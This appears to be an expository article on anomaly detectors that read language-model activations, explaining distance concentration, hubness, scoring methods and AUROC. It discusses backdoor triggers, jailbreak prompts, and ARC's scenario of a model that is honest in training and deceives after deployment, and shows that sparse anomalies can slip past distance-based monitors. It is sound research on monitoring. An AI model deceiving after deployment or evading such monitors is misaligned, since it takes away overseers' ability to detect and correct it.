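# Hubness and distance concentration in anomaly detectors that read neural network activations

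## What an activation-based anomaly detector does

An activation-based anomaly detector flags unusual inputs to a neural network. While the network processes an input, the detector reads some of the activations, the numbers the network computes along the way, and measures how far they are from the activations that trusted, normal inputs produce. A large distance gives the input a high score, and the detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Developers can attach the detector to a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, and have an alarm block the reply or send the conversation to a human reviewer.

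### From a prompt to an alarm

Suppose that somebody asks a language model for a bread recipe. The model cuts the request into tokens, units of text about as long as a word or part of one, and turns each token into a vector, which is just a list of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer keeps one vector for each token position and updates it at every layer. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the update: attention moves information between positions, a small network called a multi-layer perceptron processes the information at each position, and the layer adds both results onto the vector that came in. The vector at one layer and one token position is an activation. (Papers also say hidden state, or residual stream.)

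Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. A 20-token request therefore produces 640 activations, or about 2.6 million numbers, and the detector's builder has to choose which to use. Builders usually choose activations from the last token position. Information in these models flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so only the last position has access to the whole input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out.

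Detector builders agree less about which layer to read. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) use the final layer. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) use all the layers and score the change from each layer to the next instead of the activation itself. They do this because different attacks seem to leave their largest traces at different depths, though they call the evidence for this preliminary.

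Next comes the reference set. The builder runs a batch of trusted inputs through the same model and stores their activations from the same layer and position. The batch can be small: Min and colleagues make do with 200 examples. When a new input arrives, its activation becomes the query. The detector compares the query with the reference set and returns one number, the anomaly score, which is higher the less the query resembles the reference set. (Several papers flip the sign and report a confidence, high for normal inputs. The formulas below all put anomalies at the top.)

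A score on its own decides nothing, so the builder also needs a threshold. The standard recipe is to score some further normal inputs and pick the value $t_\alpha$ that only a small share $\alpha$ of them exceed:

$$\Pr\big(s(q) > t_\alpha \mid q \text{ normal}\big) = \alpha .$$

Setting the threshold requires only normal inputs, not anomalies. These inputs should not be scored against a reference set that contains them, because each would lie at distance zero from itself and look more normal than any new input. Min and colleagues have only 200 examples, so they leave out one at a time and score it against a final model refit on the other 199. They set $\alpha$ at 10%, while Feng and colleagues set it at 1%.

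How well a threshold works depends on the normal data used to set it. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani et al., 2026) set thresholds for a 5% false alarm rate on a tidy collection of instructions and tested them on prompts from real users. One detector flagged between 12% and 27% of the harmless prompts, depending on the model.

### What the detector should catch

The broadest target is the out-of-distribution (OOD) input, which comes from a different source or kind of data than the reference set. OOD inputs can be harmless. For example, the benchmark by Feng and colleagues includes safe conversations of the same sort as their normal data, but machine-translated into Swahili. These count as OOD because the reference set contains no Swahili.

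A backdoor trigger is a pattern that an attacker has trained a model to react to. The attacker fine-tunes an existing model on doctored data and releases the result, which behaves well until the trigger appears in a prompt. In one attack Min and colleagues test, the trigger is a particular piece of text that makes the model refuse a request it would otherwise answer. Other triggers can be much harder to spot. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) mention combinations of several phrases and triggers based on a prompt's topic.

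A jailbreak changes only the prompt, not the model. The user takes a request that the model should refuse and frames it in a way that gets the model to answer. In the well-known "DAN" prompts, for instance, the user asks the model to play a character with no rules.

With plenty of examples of each kind of failure, a developer could train a classifier to recognise them. Such classifiers, called guard models, do well on the kinds of harm in their training data but can miss failures that nobody foresaw. Feng and colleagues trained guard models on a deliberately narrow range of harms and tested them on seven kinds of failure absent from the training data, including an assistant pretending that a failed function call succeeded. The guard models often missed these failures. An anomaly detector needs only examples of normal inputs, so it has at least a chance of catching a new kind of failure.

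The detector measures novelty, not harm, so a harmless Swahili conversation can set it off as easily as a jailbreak. Feng and colleagues accept this drawback, arguing that once a person has checked that a novel input is harmless, the developer can add it to the reference set.

A more ambitious motive comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety. In 2022, Paul Christiano set out the idea of mechanistic anomaly detection in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. The example is a model that predicts what cameras will show in a vault holding a diamond. On normal data, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. On a new input, the model may predict the same picture because a thief has tampered with the cameras or left a fake. A method that could detect that the reason was not the normal one would raise the alarm without anyone having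 listed the ways to rob a vault. For safety, ARC has in mind a model that gives honest answers in training because honesty serves its own ends there, then starts to give false ones after deployment.

This differs somewhat from ordinary outlier detection. Statisticians have long defined an outlier as an observation so far from the rest that one suspects a different mechanism produced it, a definition that Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, in *LOF*, take from the statistician Hawkins. In that definition the mechanism is whatever generated the data, while ARC means the mechanism inside the model. ARC notes that a model can handle a strange input in the normal way, or an innocuous one in a strange way. ARC planned to find formal explanations of a model's behaviour and check whether they still held on a new input, which nobody knew how to do for a large network. The plan did not involve measuring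 distances.

Distance between activations is an easily computed proxy for that. It relies on the hypothesis that anomalous examples make the network behave in ways that are statistical outliers, as Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) put it in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Keenan and colleagues object that attackers can craft harmful inputs whose activations look normal, so they build a detector that doesn't use activations. Still, most research in this area uses activations. Backdoors are the usual test case because a researcher can plant a trigger at will but cannot produce a naturally deceptive model on demand.

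### Ways to compute the score

Under a 1969 definition, an outlier is a sample that deviates markedly from the others. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) notes that this leaves open what counts as deviation and how much of it is marked. The threshold sets how much deviation is enough, and detectors fall into three families by how they measure it. Here $q$ is the query and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is the reference set.

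Nearest-neighbour detectors use the distance from the query to its $k$-th nearest reference point, $x_{(k)}$:

$$s_{\text{kNN}}(q) = \lVert q - x_{(k)} \rVert .$$

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) argued for using this score on image classifiers. They first divide every vector by its length, so that only its direction affects the score. In one experiment, they use $k = 50$ and a reference set of 50,000 training images. The score is appealing because it assumes nothing about the shape of the data.

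Mahalanobis detectors summarise the whole reference set by its mean $\mu$ and its covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how far the data spread in each direction:

$$s_{\text{M}}(q) = \sqrt{(q-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (q-\mu)} .$$

This measures distance from the mean in units of the reference data's spread in that direction. A query 3 units from the mean scores 1, which is normal, if the reference data have a standard deviation of 3 in that direction, but it scores 6 if the standard deviation is 0.5. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) applied this to the internal features of image classifiers, computing a separate mean for each class of image and using the distance to the closest one as the score. Min and colleagues simplify the method by treating each of the 4,096 coordinates at each layer separately.

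Density-based detectors ask how crowded the space is around the query. The best known of them, the local outlier factor (LOF) of Breunig and colleagues, compares the crowding around the query with the crowding around its neighbours:

$$\text{LOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{o \in N_k(q)} \frac{\text{lrd}_k(o)}{\text{lrd}_k(q)} .$$

Here $N_k(q)$ is the set of the query's $k$ nearest reference points, and $\text{lrd}_k$, the local reachability density, is one divided by the average distance from a point to its own $k$ nearest neighbours. The distance to a neighbour counts as at least that neighbour's own $k$-th-neighbour distance, which smooths out chance variation. The score is close to 1 deep inside a cluster and rises where the query sits in emptier space than its neighbours do. Breunig and colleagues motivate the comparison with a loose cluster of 400 points, a tight cluster of 100 and a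 stray point just outside the tight one. LOF can catch the stray without also flagging many of the loose cluster's points, but no single cut-off on distance can, because the stray is closer to its neighbours than those points are to theirs.

The other way to estimate density is to fit a probability model $p$ to the reference set and use $-\log p(q)$ as the score. The families overlap when the model is a single Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions), because the score then equals half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant and ranks all queries exactly as that distance does.

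### How to grade a detector

Most papers grade a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name is worse than the thing. Draw one anomaly and one normal input at random, with scores $S^+$ and $S^-$. Then, as Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-) ,$$

which is the chance that the anomaly scores higher, with ties counting half. A perfect detector has 1, and a coin toss 0.5.

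AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a detector in use needs one. Recall at a fixed false positive rate measures performance at a specific threshold. The threshold is set so that a chosen share of normal inputs, say 1%, triggers the alarm, and recall is the share of anomalies that exceed it. Even a 1% false positive rate means 10,000 false alarms a day if the detector sees a million harmless prompts daily.

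A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch few anomalies at a low false positive rate. For example, a detector might score 1,000 normal inputs and 100 anomalies, giving 970 of the normal inputs low scores and the other 30 very high ones. Five anomalies score above every normal input, and the other 95 score above the 970 but below the 30. The anomaly scores higher in 5 × 1,000 + 95 × 970 = 97,150 of the 100,000 possible pairs of an anomaly and a normal input, so the AUROC is 0.97. But a threshold that flags only 10 normal inputs, a 1% false positive rate, must fall among the 30 high scores, so it catches only 5 of the 100 anomalies. At a 5% false positive rate, the same detector catches all of them.

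A detector can combine a high AUROC with low recall in less contrived cases too. If the scores of normal inputs and of anomalies follow two bell curves of equal width, with means two standard deviations apart, the AUROC is 0.92 but recall at a 1% false positive rate is 37%.

Gao reports gaps of this sort for monitors that were trained on labelled examples. One had an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64% of its targets at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms. Another had an AUROC of 0.922 and caught none of its 38 targets, but that comparison is harsher because the AUROC was computed on single attempts at a task, while the alarm covered ten attempts at once.

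Setting a threshold for a low false positive rate also requires many normal examples. By Gao's formula, 95% confidence that a threshold keeps the false positive rate within 5% requires 59 independent normal examples, and a limit of 1% requires 299.

The 30 high-scoring normal inputs in the invented example could be truly odd, or they could be ordinary inputs that the geometry of the space has put far from everything else. Every score in this section rests on distances between vectors of thousands of numbers. With that many dimensions, distances can become uninformative because they tend to be nearly equal, an effect known as distance concentration. A few points, called hubs, can also be near neighbours of very many others, while a great many points are near neighbours of none. Either effect could in principle hide an anomaly or push a normal input over the threshold. Neither has to, since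 activations may vary in far fewer independent directions than 4,096, and a detector might work well despite lopsided neighbourhoods. The question is whether the two effects harm these detectors in practice.

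## How distance concentration hides some anomalies and exposes others

When distances concentrate, a query's nearest reference point is hardly closer to it than its farthest. A distance-based detector can still work, because it needs to separate anomalous queries from normal ones rather than near reference points from far ones. Concentration can make that separation easier or harder.

### The theorem and its converse

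The standard result dates from 1999 and comes from research on database search, by Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* Let $D$ be the distance from a random query to a random reference point in $d$ dimensions, and let $D_{\min}$ and $D_{\max}$ be the smallest and largest of the query's distances to $n$ reference points. Suppose that for some fixed power $p > 0$

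$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(D^p)}{\big(\mathbb{E}[D^p]\big)^2} \to 0 \quad \text{as } d \to \infty .$$

Then, for every $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$\Pr\big(D_{\max} \le (1+\varepsilon)\, D_{\min}\big) \to 1 .$$

The fraction in the condition is the relative variance, which for $p = 1$ is the variance of the distance divided by its squared mean. In the proof, dividing $D^p$ by its mean gives a variable with mean 1 and a variance that shrinks to zero as $d$ grows, so the variable is almost certainly close to 1 when $d$ is large. Since $n$ stays fixed, all $n$ distances, including the smallest and the largest, get close to their common mean together.

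Distance concentration does not require independent coordinates. Beyer and colleagues give an example in which distances concentrate even though every coordinate correlates with every other. In another of their examples, all coordinates are copies of each other, so the points lie on a line and the condition for concentration fails however many coordinates are added.

A limit theorem doesn't show how many dimensions it takes for distances to concentrate, so the researchers ran simulations with a million points. When the coordinates were uniform and independent, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only four times as far in 20 dimensions. Points on a plane inside the larger space behaved like two-dimensional data with up to 100 coordinates.

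Ten years later, Durrant and Kabán, in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*, proved the converse. If $D_{\max}/D_{\min}$ tends to 1, the relative variance must tend to zero, provided the sample is large enough for the mean of $D^p$ to lie between its smallest and largest observed values. So the contrast between near and far persists if the relative variance does not tend to zero. This makes the relative variance a useful diagnostic, because anyone can estimate it from a sample of activations.

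### Distances at 4,096 dimensions

In the simplest case, the coordinates of the reference set are independent and standard normal. The difference between two points then has variance 2 in each coordinate, so their squared distance averages $2d$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8d}$. The distance itself is about $\sqrt{2d}$, with a standard deviation near 1 whatever $d$ is. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) plots 10,000 such distances. In 300 dimensions, most are around 25 and none is below 20.

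At $d = 4{,}096$, the dimension of Llama-3-8B's activations, the mean distance is 90.5. Distances from one typical query have a standard deviation of 0.87, a little less than distances between random pairs, and the extremes of 10,000 normal draws lie about 3.85 standard deviations from the mean. The nearest of 10,000 reference points is therefore about 87 from the query and the farthest about 94, a difference of only 8%. At $d = 50$, the farthest point would be about twice as far away as the nearest.

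However, the gap itself is between six and seven units in both cases, and only the mean has grown. A detector's threshold is an absolute number, so if the nearest-neighbour distance is around 87 for nearly all normal queries, a query with a distance of 90 stands out, even though 90 is only 3% more than 87. Detection depends on how far an anomaly moves the score compared with how much the score varies among normal queries.

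### A shift and a stretch

The score is the squared distance from the centre, which for this reference set equals the squared Mahalanobis distance. Among normal queries it averages $d = 4{,}096$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d} = 90.5$. The mean distance between two points is also $\sqrt{2d}$, but this is a coincidence of the formulas. An anomaly counts as standing out if its average score is three standard deviations above the normal mean, a level that roughly one normal query in 700 exceeds.

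Suppose an anomaly shifts an otherwise normal activation by $\delta$ units in a single direction. This adds $\delta^2$ to the average score, so the anomaly needs $\delta^2 = 3 \times 90.5$, or $\delta = 16.5$, to stand out. If the builder knew the direction, the detector could measure along it alone and ignore the other 4,095, which add only noise. Normal queries have a standard deviation of 1 along that direction, so a shift of 3 would be enough.

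Suppose instead that the anomaly has a 5% larger spread in every coordinate. No single coordinate looks odd, but the average squared distance rises by a factor of $1.05^2$, which adds 420 to the score, or 4.6 standard deviations.

| Dimensions | Shift needed, unknown direction | Shift needed, known direction | How far a 5% larger spread stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.5 units | 3 units | 0.5 standard deviations |
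| 500 | 9.7 units | 3 units | 1.6 standard deviations |
| 4,096 | 16.5 units | 3 units | 4.6 standard deviations |

The shift needed grows with the fourth root of $d$, while the signal from the larger spread grows with its square root.

The difference follows from Pythagoras' theorem. A typical activation here lies 64 units from the centre, and in so many dimensions it is nearly at right angles to any direction fixed in advance. A 16.5-unit shift in such a direction therefore increases its distance from the centre to only $\sqrt{64^2 + 16.5^2} = 66.1$ units. Stretching the activation by 5% moves it just 3.2 units, but directly away from the centre, so its distance rises to 67.2. Distances to the reference points change in much the same way. The 16.5-unit shift raises their average from 90.5 to 92.0, which is well inside the range from 87 to 94.

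Concentration hides sparse anomalies, which differ from normal in a few directions, and exposes diffuse ones, which differ slightly in thousands. A backdoor that added one new feature to an otherwise ordinary activation would be sparse. Text in a language missing from the reference set might well be diffuse. A detector that flags only high scores catches diffuse anomalies only when their spread is larger than normal. A query with a 5% smaller spread scores 4.4 standard deviations below average, so this detector would rate it more normal than almost any normal input.

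### Changing the norm

One proposed remedy for concentration is to change the norm used to measure distance. The $L_p$ norm of a vector is $\big(\sum_i |x_i|^p\big)^{1/p}$, which is Euclidean length at $p = 2$ and the sum of absolute values at $p = 1$. Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim showed in *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space* (2001) that for independent, identically distributed coordinates, the gap $D_{\max} - D_{\min}$ scales as $d^{1/p - 1/2}$. It grows with dimension at $p = 1$, stays bounded at $p = 2$ and shrinks to zero for larger $p$. Relative to $D_{\min}$, the gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$ under every norm they analysed, but the constant factor is larger for small $p$.

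They recommend $p = 1$, or even fractions below 1. On the standard Musk dataset, they counted how many near neighbours belonged to the same class as the query, and found 998 at $p = 0.1$, 683 at $p = 1$ and 405 at $p = 2$. Most of their other datasets show a milder version of the trend. For some data, however, a fractional norm concentrates more than the Euclidean one.

The advice can make an anomaly detector worse, because contrast among normal points is part of the noise. The Gaussian example shows this when the score is $\sum_i |x_i|^p$. The table shows by how many standard deviations each anomaly raises the score at $d = 4{,}096$.

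| $p$ | 16.5-unit shift in one coordinate | The same shift, spread evenly over all coordinates | 5% larger spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 120 | 2.6 | 4.2 |

The norm with $p = 1$ gives more contrast than the Euclidean norm but does worse on all three anomalies. The norm with $p = 4$ gives less contrast but is very good at detecting a large deviation in one coordinate, because it magnifies large values. Choosing a norm therefore means making an assumption about what the anomaly looks like. The Euclidean norm is the neutral choice because it treats a shift the same way whatever its direction.

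### Concentration and irrelevant coordinates

Irrelevant coordinates make the sparse anomaly hard to detect. Researchers on outlier detection treat this problem as separate from concentration. *A survey on unsupervised outlier detection in high‐dimensional numerical data* (2012) criticizes the habit of grouping the two together as the "curse of dimensionality". In *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, a tutorial based on the survey, Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012) conclude that concentration "per se is not the main problem".

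One demonstration uses 100,000 random points and one planted outlier. When the outlier was two standard deviations from the mean in every coordinate, it stood out more as the number of dimensions grew. When the number of dimensions was fixed at 100 and the outlier deviated in only some coordinates, the ordinary random values in the rest could mask it.

A coordinate two standard deviations from its mean adds 4 to the squared-distance score, compared with an average of 1 for an ordinary coordinate. For an outlier with deviations of this size to score three standard deviations above the average score, it needs about 14 deviant coordinates out of 100, or about 91 out of 4,096. The number needed rises with dimension, but the share falls from 14% to 2%.

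Builders can't simply discard the irrelevant coordinates, because coordinates that are irrelevant to one anomaly may reveal another. *High-Dimensional Outlier Detection* illustrates this with four two-dimensional views of the same data. One point is an outlier only in the first view, another is an outlier only in the fourth, and the other two views show no outliers.

Checking every coordinate separately also produces false alarms. A normally distributed value lies more than three standard deviations out only 0.27% of the time, but Zimek and colleagues calculate that just 6.7% of points in 1,000 dimensions have no such value. In 4,096 dimensions, only about one point in 65,000 has none. To keep false alarms as rare as before, a detector that checks all 4,096 coordinates has to raise its limit from 3 to about 5.1 standard deviations. That is still far better than 16.5, but it works only if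 the anomaly lies along a coordinate, because a shift spread over many coordinates can be large without being large in any one of them.

Houle, Kriegel and colleagues (2010), in *Can Shared-Neighbor Distances Defeat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, stress that distances can have poor contrast even when every coordinate is relevant, and good contrast even when many are not. Vandaele, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *The Curse Revisited*, derive conditions under which a point's neighbours in noisy data are still likely to be its true neighbours, even though the distances concentrate.

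Ghosal, Sun and Li (2024) argue in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* that concentration limits the nearest-neighbour score that Sun and colleagues proposed for image classifiers. They imagine 50,000 points scattered evenly through a cube with 2,048 dimensions and sides of length 1. A smaller cube would need sides of 0.9958 to contain ten of the points. But this assumes that the activations fill all 2,048 dimensions. If they filled only 20, the smaller cube would need sides of only 0.65.

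Ghosal and colleagues also prove a lower bound for density estimates based on nearest-neighbour distances. The gap in estimated density between normal and anomalous inputs is at least the true gap minus an error term of order $(k/n)^{1/d} + k^{-1/2}$, which grows with $d$. Because this is a lower bound, a large error term removes a guarantee that the detector will succeed but doesn't show that it will fail.

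Their remedy is to train the classifier so that each prediction depends on a subset of its features. With CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, as the normal data, the share of anomalies missed at a 5% false positive rate fell from 47% to 31% on average. But the new training changes what the features represent as well as how many of them matter, so the improvement doesn't show that concentration caused the original errors. Reducing the influence of irrelevant features would explain it at least as well.

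### Intrinsic dimension

All the Gaussian figures above assume 4,096 independent directions of equal spread. Real activations have correlated coordinates, and the relative variance shows what difference that makes. For Gaussian data with variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ along its principal directions,

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(D^2)}{\big(\mathbb{E}[D^2]\big)^2} = \frac{2}{d_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} .$$

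The quantity $d_{\text{eff}}$, known as the participation ratio, measures how many directions the data effectively vary in. It equals $d$ when all the variances are equal, and 20 when 20 directions share all the variance equally. Euclidean distances concentrate about as much as they would in $d_{\text{eff}}$ independent dimensions, however many coordinates the vectors have. In one of Beyer and colleagues' examples, the variances are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The distances concentrate in the limit, but very slowly, because $d_{\text{eff}}$ is only 48 even with 4,096 coordinates.

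Faint noise can undo much of this protection if it is spread over enough directions. If 20 directions have a standard deviation of 1, and noise gives the other 4,076 a standard deviation of 0.1, the participation ratio rises from 20 to 181. Mahalanobis distance removes the protection altogether because it rescales every direction to the same spread, so all 4,096 dimensions count equally.

Durrant and Kabán analyse data like this, where each coordinate mixes a few shared factors with its own independent noise. Distances keep their contrast as long as the number of coordinates the factors affect grows in proportion to the total. By their formula, with one Gaussian factor and noise of equal variance, the relative variance of the squared length settles at 0.5 if the factor affects every coordinate. If the factor affects one coordinate in ten, the relative variance settles at 0.017, about the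 same as for 121 independent dimensions.

Durrant and Kabán also challenge the idea that the number of factors must be small to prevent concentration. In one simulation with 1,000 factors, the distances still did not concentrate. The coefficients were random numbers between 0 and 3, and because none was negative, all the factors shifted the data in roughly the same direction. If the coefficients were uniformly distributed, the participation ratio $d_{\text{eff}}$ was below 2. When they made the factors shift the data at right angles to one another, the distances concentrated.

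In real data, too, the number of coordinates is a poor guide to how concentrated distances are. Durrant and Kabán compared gene activity measurements with collections of text documents, all with thousands of coordinates, and found that distances were much more concentrated in the gene data. In the most concentrated gene dataset, for every sample, half of the other samples lay within 1.67 times the squared distance to the nearest one. The text collection with the most coordinates, 13,649, had well-spread distances. Sample size may explain part of the difference, because a small sample is less likely to contain a close neighbour. That gene dataset had only 25 samples, while the text collection had 1,740 papers.

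Clusters also create contrast between distances. If the reference set contains well-separated groups, such as recipes and computer code, a query about bread is much closer to the recipes than to the code, even if all the recipes are about equally far from it. Houle and colleagues point out that more dimensions can even improve the separation if they carry information about the groups. Beyer and colleagues add that the benefit depends on the query falling inside a cluster, because the clusters can become equally distant from other queries. An anomaly may well fall outside every cluster. This is not a problem for a detector, which only has to determine whether the query is unusually far from the nearest cluster, not which cluster that is.

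### Estimating the dimension

The participation ratio counts straight directions across the whole dataset, so it can overstate the dimension of curved data. Points along a thin curve that winds through 50 directions can have a participation ratio near 50, although the curve is one-dimensional. Other estimators are based on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. In $m$ dimensions, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by $2^m$. If doubling the radius around a query raises the number of reference points inside from 10 to 40, the data are about two-dimensional there.

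Houle (2015), in *Inlierness, Outlierness, Hubness and Discriminability*, turns this into a definition that works for any distribution of distances. Let $F(r)$ be the probability that a random point lies within distance $r$ of the query. The local intrinsic dimensionality is the limit, as $r$ shrinks to zero, of

$$\frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)} ,$$

which is the percentage growth in neighbours per percentage growth in radius. In 20 dimensions, widening the radius by 1% brings in about 22% more points. Houle proves that the same quantity measures how poorly distance discriminates between points, which is why intrinsic dimension and loss of contrast go together.

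Amsaleg, Girard and colleagues study how to estimate this dimension from a sample. A common formula, the Hill estimator, uses the distances $r_1 \le \dots \le r_k$ from the query to its $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\hat m = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1} .$$

When the neighbours are all about equally far away, the logarithms are close to zero and the estimate is large. The two-nearest-neighbour method needs only the distances to the first and second neighbours, $r_1$ and $r_2$. It takes the ratio $r_2/r_1$ at every point. Where the density is roughly even, this ratio exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-m}$ in $m$ dimensions, so its median is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.035 in 20.

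These estimates become unreliable when the dimension is high. Doubling the radius in 13 dimensions multiplies the number of neighbours by about $2^{13}$, or 8,192, so with 10,000 reference points this method can't give an estimate above about 13. The ratio methods have no such ceiling, but they tend to underestimate the dimension because they assume an even density out to the neighbours they use, and in high dimensions even the nearest neighbours are far away.

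A low estimate of dimension can be correct and still mislead. Beyer and colleagues give the example of random corners of a cube in $d$ dimensions. A finite set of corners has dimension zero by the usual fractal definition, yet distances between random corners concentrate even more than distances between random points inside the cube. The relative variance of the squared distances is worth computing alongside any estimate of dimension because it measures this concentration directly. For the corners, it is $1/d$.

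## How hubs and antihubs form

Every query has a nearest reference point, even when the distances differ very little. In high dimensions, that point is often one of a few hubs, an effect called hubness.

### Counting neighbour lists

The k-occurrence of a point $x$ in a dataset, written $N_k(x)$, is the number of points that have $x$ among their $k$ nearest neighbours. A hub is a point with a very high k-occurrence, and an antihub is a point with a k-occurrence of zero or nearly zero. The cut-off for a hub is a matter of choice. Nielsen and colleagues use $k = 10$ and count a point as a hub if its k-occurrence is at least 100.

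The average k-occurrence is always $k$, because the $n$ points fill $n$ lists with $k$ places each. Since hubs appear in far more than $k$ lists, other points must appear in fewer. With 10,000 points and $k = 10$, there are 100,000 places. If 100 hubs appear in 500 lists each, they take half of the places, and the other 9,900 points appear in about five lists each on average.

The usual measure of hubness is the k-skewness, which is the skewness of the k-occurrences:

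$$S_{N_k} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(N_k - \mu)^3\big]}{\sigma^3} ,$$

where $\mu$ is their mean and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. It is zero if the distribution is symmetric, and large if most points fall a little below the average and a few lie far above it. Because the formula cubes the deviations, a handful of extreme hubs can account for most of the value.

### Hubness in simulated and real data

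The standard study is *Hubs in Space* by Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010). They generated 10,000 points with independent coordinates and computed k-occurrences for $k = 5$ using Euclidean distance. The last column gives the rank correlation between a point's k-occurrence and its distance from the mean for the normal data.

| Dimensions | k-skewness, uniform coordinates | k-skewness, normal coordinates | Correlation with distance from the mean |
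|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| 20 | 1.54 | 2.06 | −0.88 |
| 100 | 5.45 | 19.21 | −0.87 |

In three dimensions, a point's position hardly affects how many nearest-neighbor lists it appears in. By 20 dimensions, points near the mean are hubs and points far from it are antihubs.

They then examined 50 real datasets with between 3 and 100,000 coordinates, including medical records, gene activity measurements and text. Hubness was common but usually milder than in the simulations. The k-skewness had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of coordinates and 0.80 with an estimate of intrinsic dimension. To test whether intrinsic dimension was responsible, they shuffled the values of each coordinate among the points. This preserves the distribution of each coordinate but destroys the relationships between coordinates, so the data spread into all the available dimensions. In a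 dataset of handwritten digits with 216 coordinates, shuffling raised the k-skewness from 0.8 to 5.5.

Intrinsic dimension alone doesn't determine how strong hubness is. A collection of newsgroup posts had an estimated intrinsic dimension above 3,000 and a k-skewness of 2.0, while a collection of movie reviews had an estimated dimension of 55 and a k-skewness of 8.8.

Real data also tend to form clusters, and their hubs lie near the centres of clusters more than near the overall mean. For the handwritten digits, k-occurrence had a correlation of only −0.11 with distance from the overall mean, but −0.69 with distance from the nearest cluster's mean. The second figure somewhat exaggerates the relationship, because the researchers chose the number of clusters that made the correlation strongest. The difference is still large, and most of the other datasets show it too.

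### Why points near the centre become hubs

In the Gaussian example from the previous section, 10,000 reference points and 10,000 queries each have 4,096 independent standard normal coordinates, and $k = 10$. A reference point at the exact centre would be about 64 units from every query, while the nearest other reference point would be about 87 units away, so the central point would be in every query's list of nearest neighbours. The actual reference points are all far from the centre, but one that is slightly closer to it than the rest still becomes a hub.

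The squared distance between a query $q$ and a reference point $y$ is

$$\lVert q - y \rVert^2 = \lVert q \rVert^2 + \lVert y \rVert^2 - 2\, q \cdot y .$$

The term $\lVert q \rVert^2$ is the same for all reference points, so it can't affect which of them are nearest. The ranking depends on

$$T = \lVert y \rVert^2 - 2\, q \cdot y ,$$

and the ten reference points with the lowest $T$ make the list. The squared norm $\lVert y \rVert^2$ belongs to the reference point and counts for or against it with every query. The other term depends on whether $q$ and $y$ happen to point in similar directions, which is a new draw of luck for each query.

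As before, $\lVert y \rVert^2$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d} = 90.5$. A typical query has length 64, so $2\, q \cdot y$ has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $2 \times 64 = 128$. The two terms are uncorrelated, so the standard deviation of $T$ is

$$\sqrt{90.5^2 + 128^2} = 156.8 .$$

The ten nearest of 10,000 points are the lowest 0.1%. In a normal distribution, the lowest 0.1% lie at least 3.09 standard deviations below the mean, so a reference point is among the ten nearest if its $T$ is at least $3.09 \times 156.8 = 484$ below the mean.

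Now take a reference point whose squared norm is two standard deviations, or 181, below average. Its distance from the centre is 62.6 instead of 64, which is only about 2% nearer. It already has 181 of the 484 it needs, so luck has to supply just 303, which is 2.37 standard deviations of $2\, q \cdot y$. The probability of that is 0.0089, so over 10,000 queries the point should appear in about 89 lists. (The normal approximation costs little here, since the exact distributions give 90.)

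A reference point whose squared norm is two standard deviations above average enters a query's nearest-neighbor list only if random variation lowers its squared distance to the query by $484 + 181 = 665$, or 5.2 standard deviations. The probability of this is about one in ten million per query, so the point will almost certainly appear in no lists.

| Squared norm of the reference point | Expected number of lists |
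|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations low | 480 |
| 2 standard deviations low | 89 |
| 1 standard deviation low | 10 |
| Average | 0.8 |
| 1 standard deviation high | 0.04 |
| 2 standard deviations high | 0.001 |

The average k-occurrence is 10, but a reference point at an average distance from the centre appears in less than one list. The most central 2% of reference points fill more than 40% of all places in the lists, and more than 40% of reference points appear in none.

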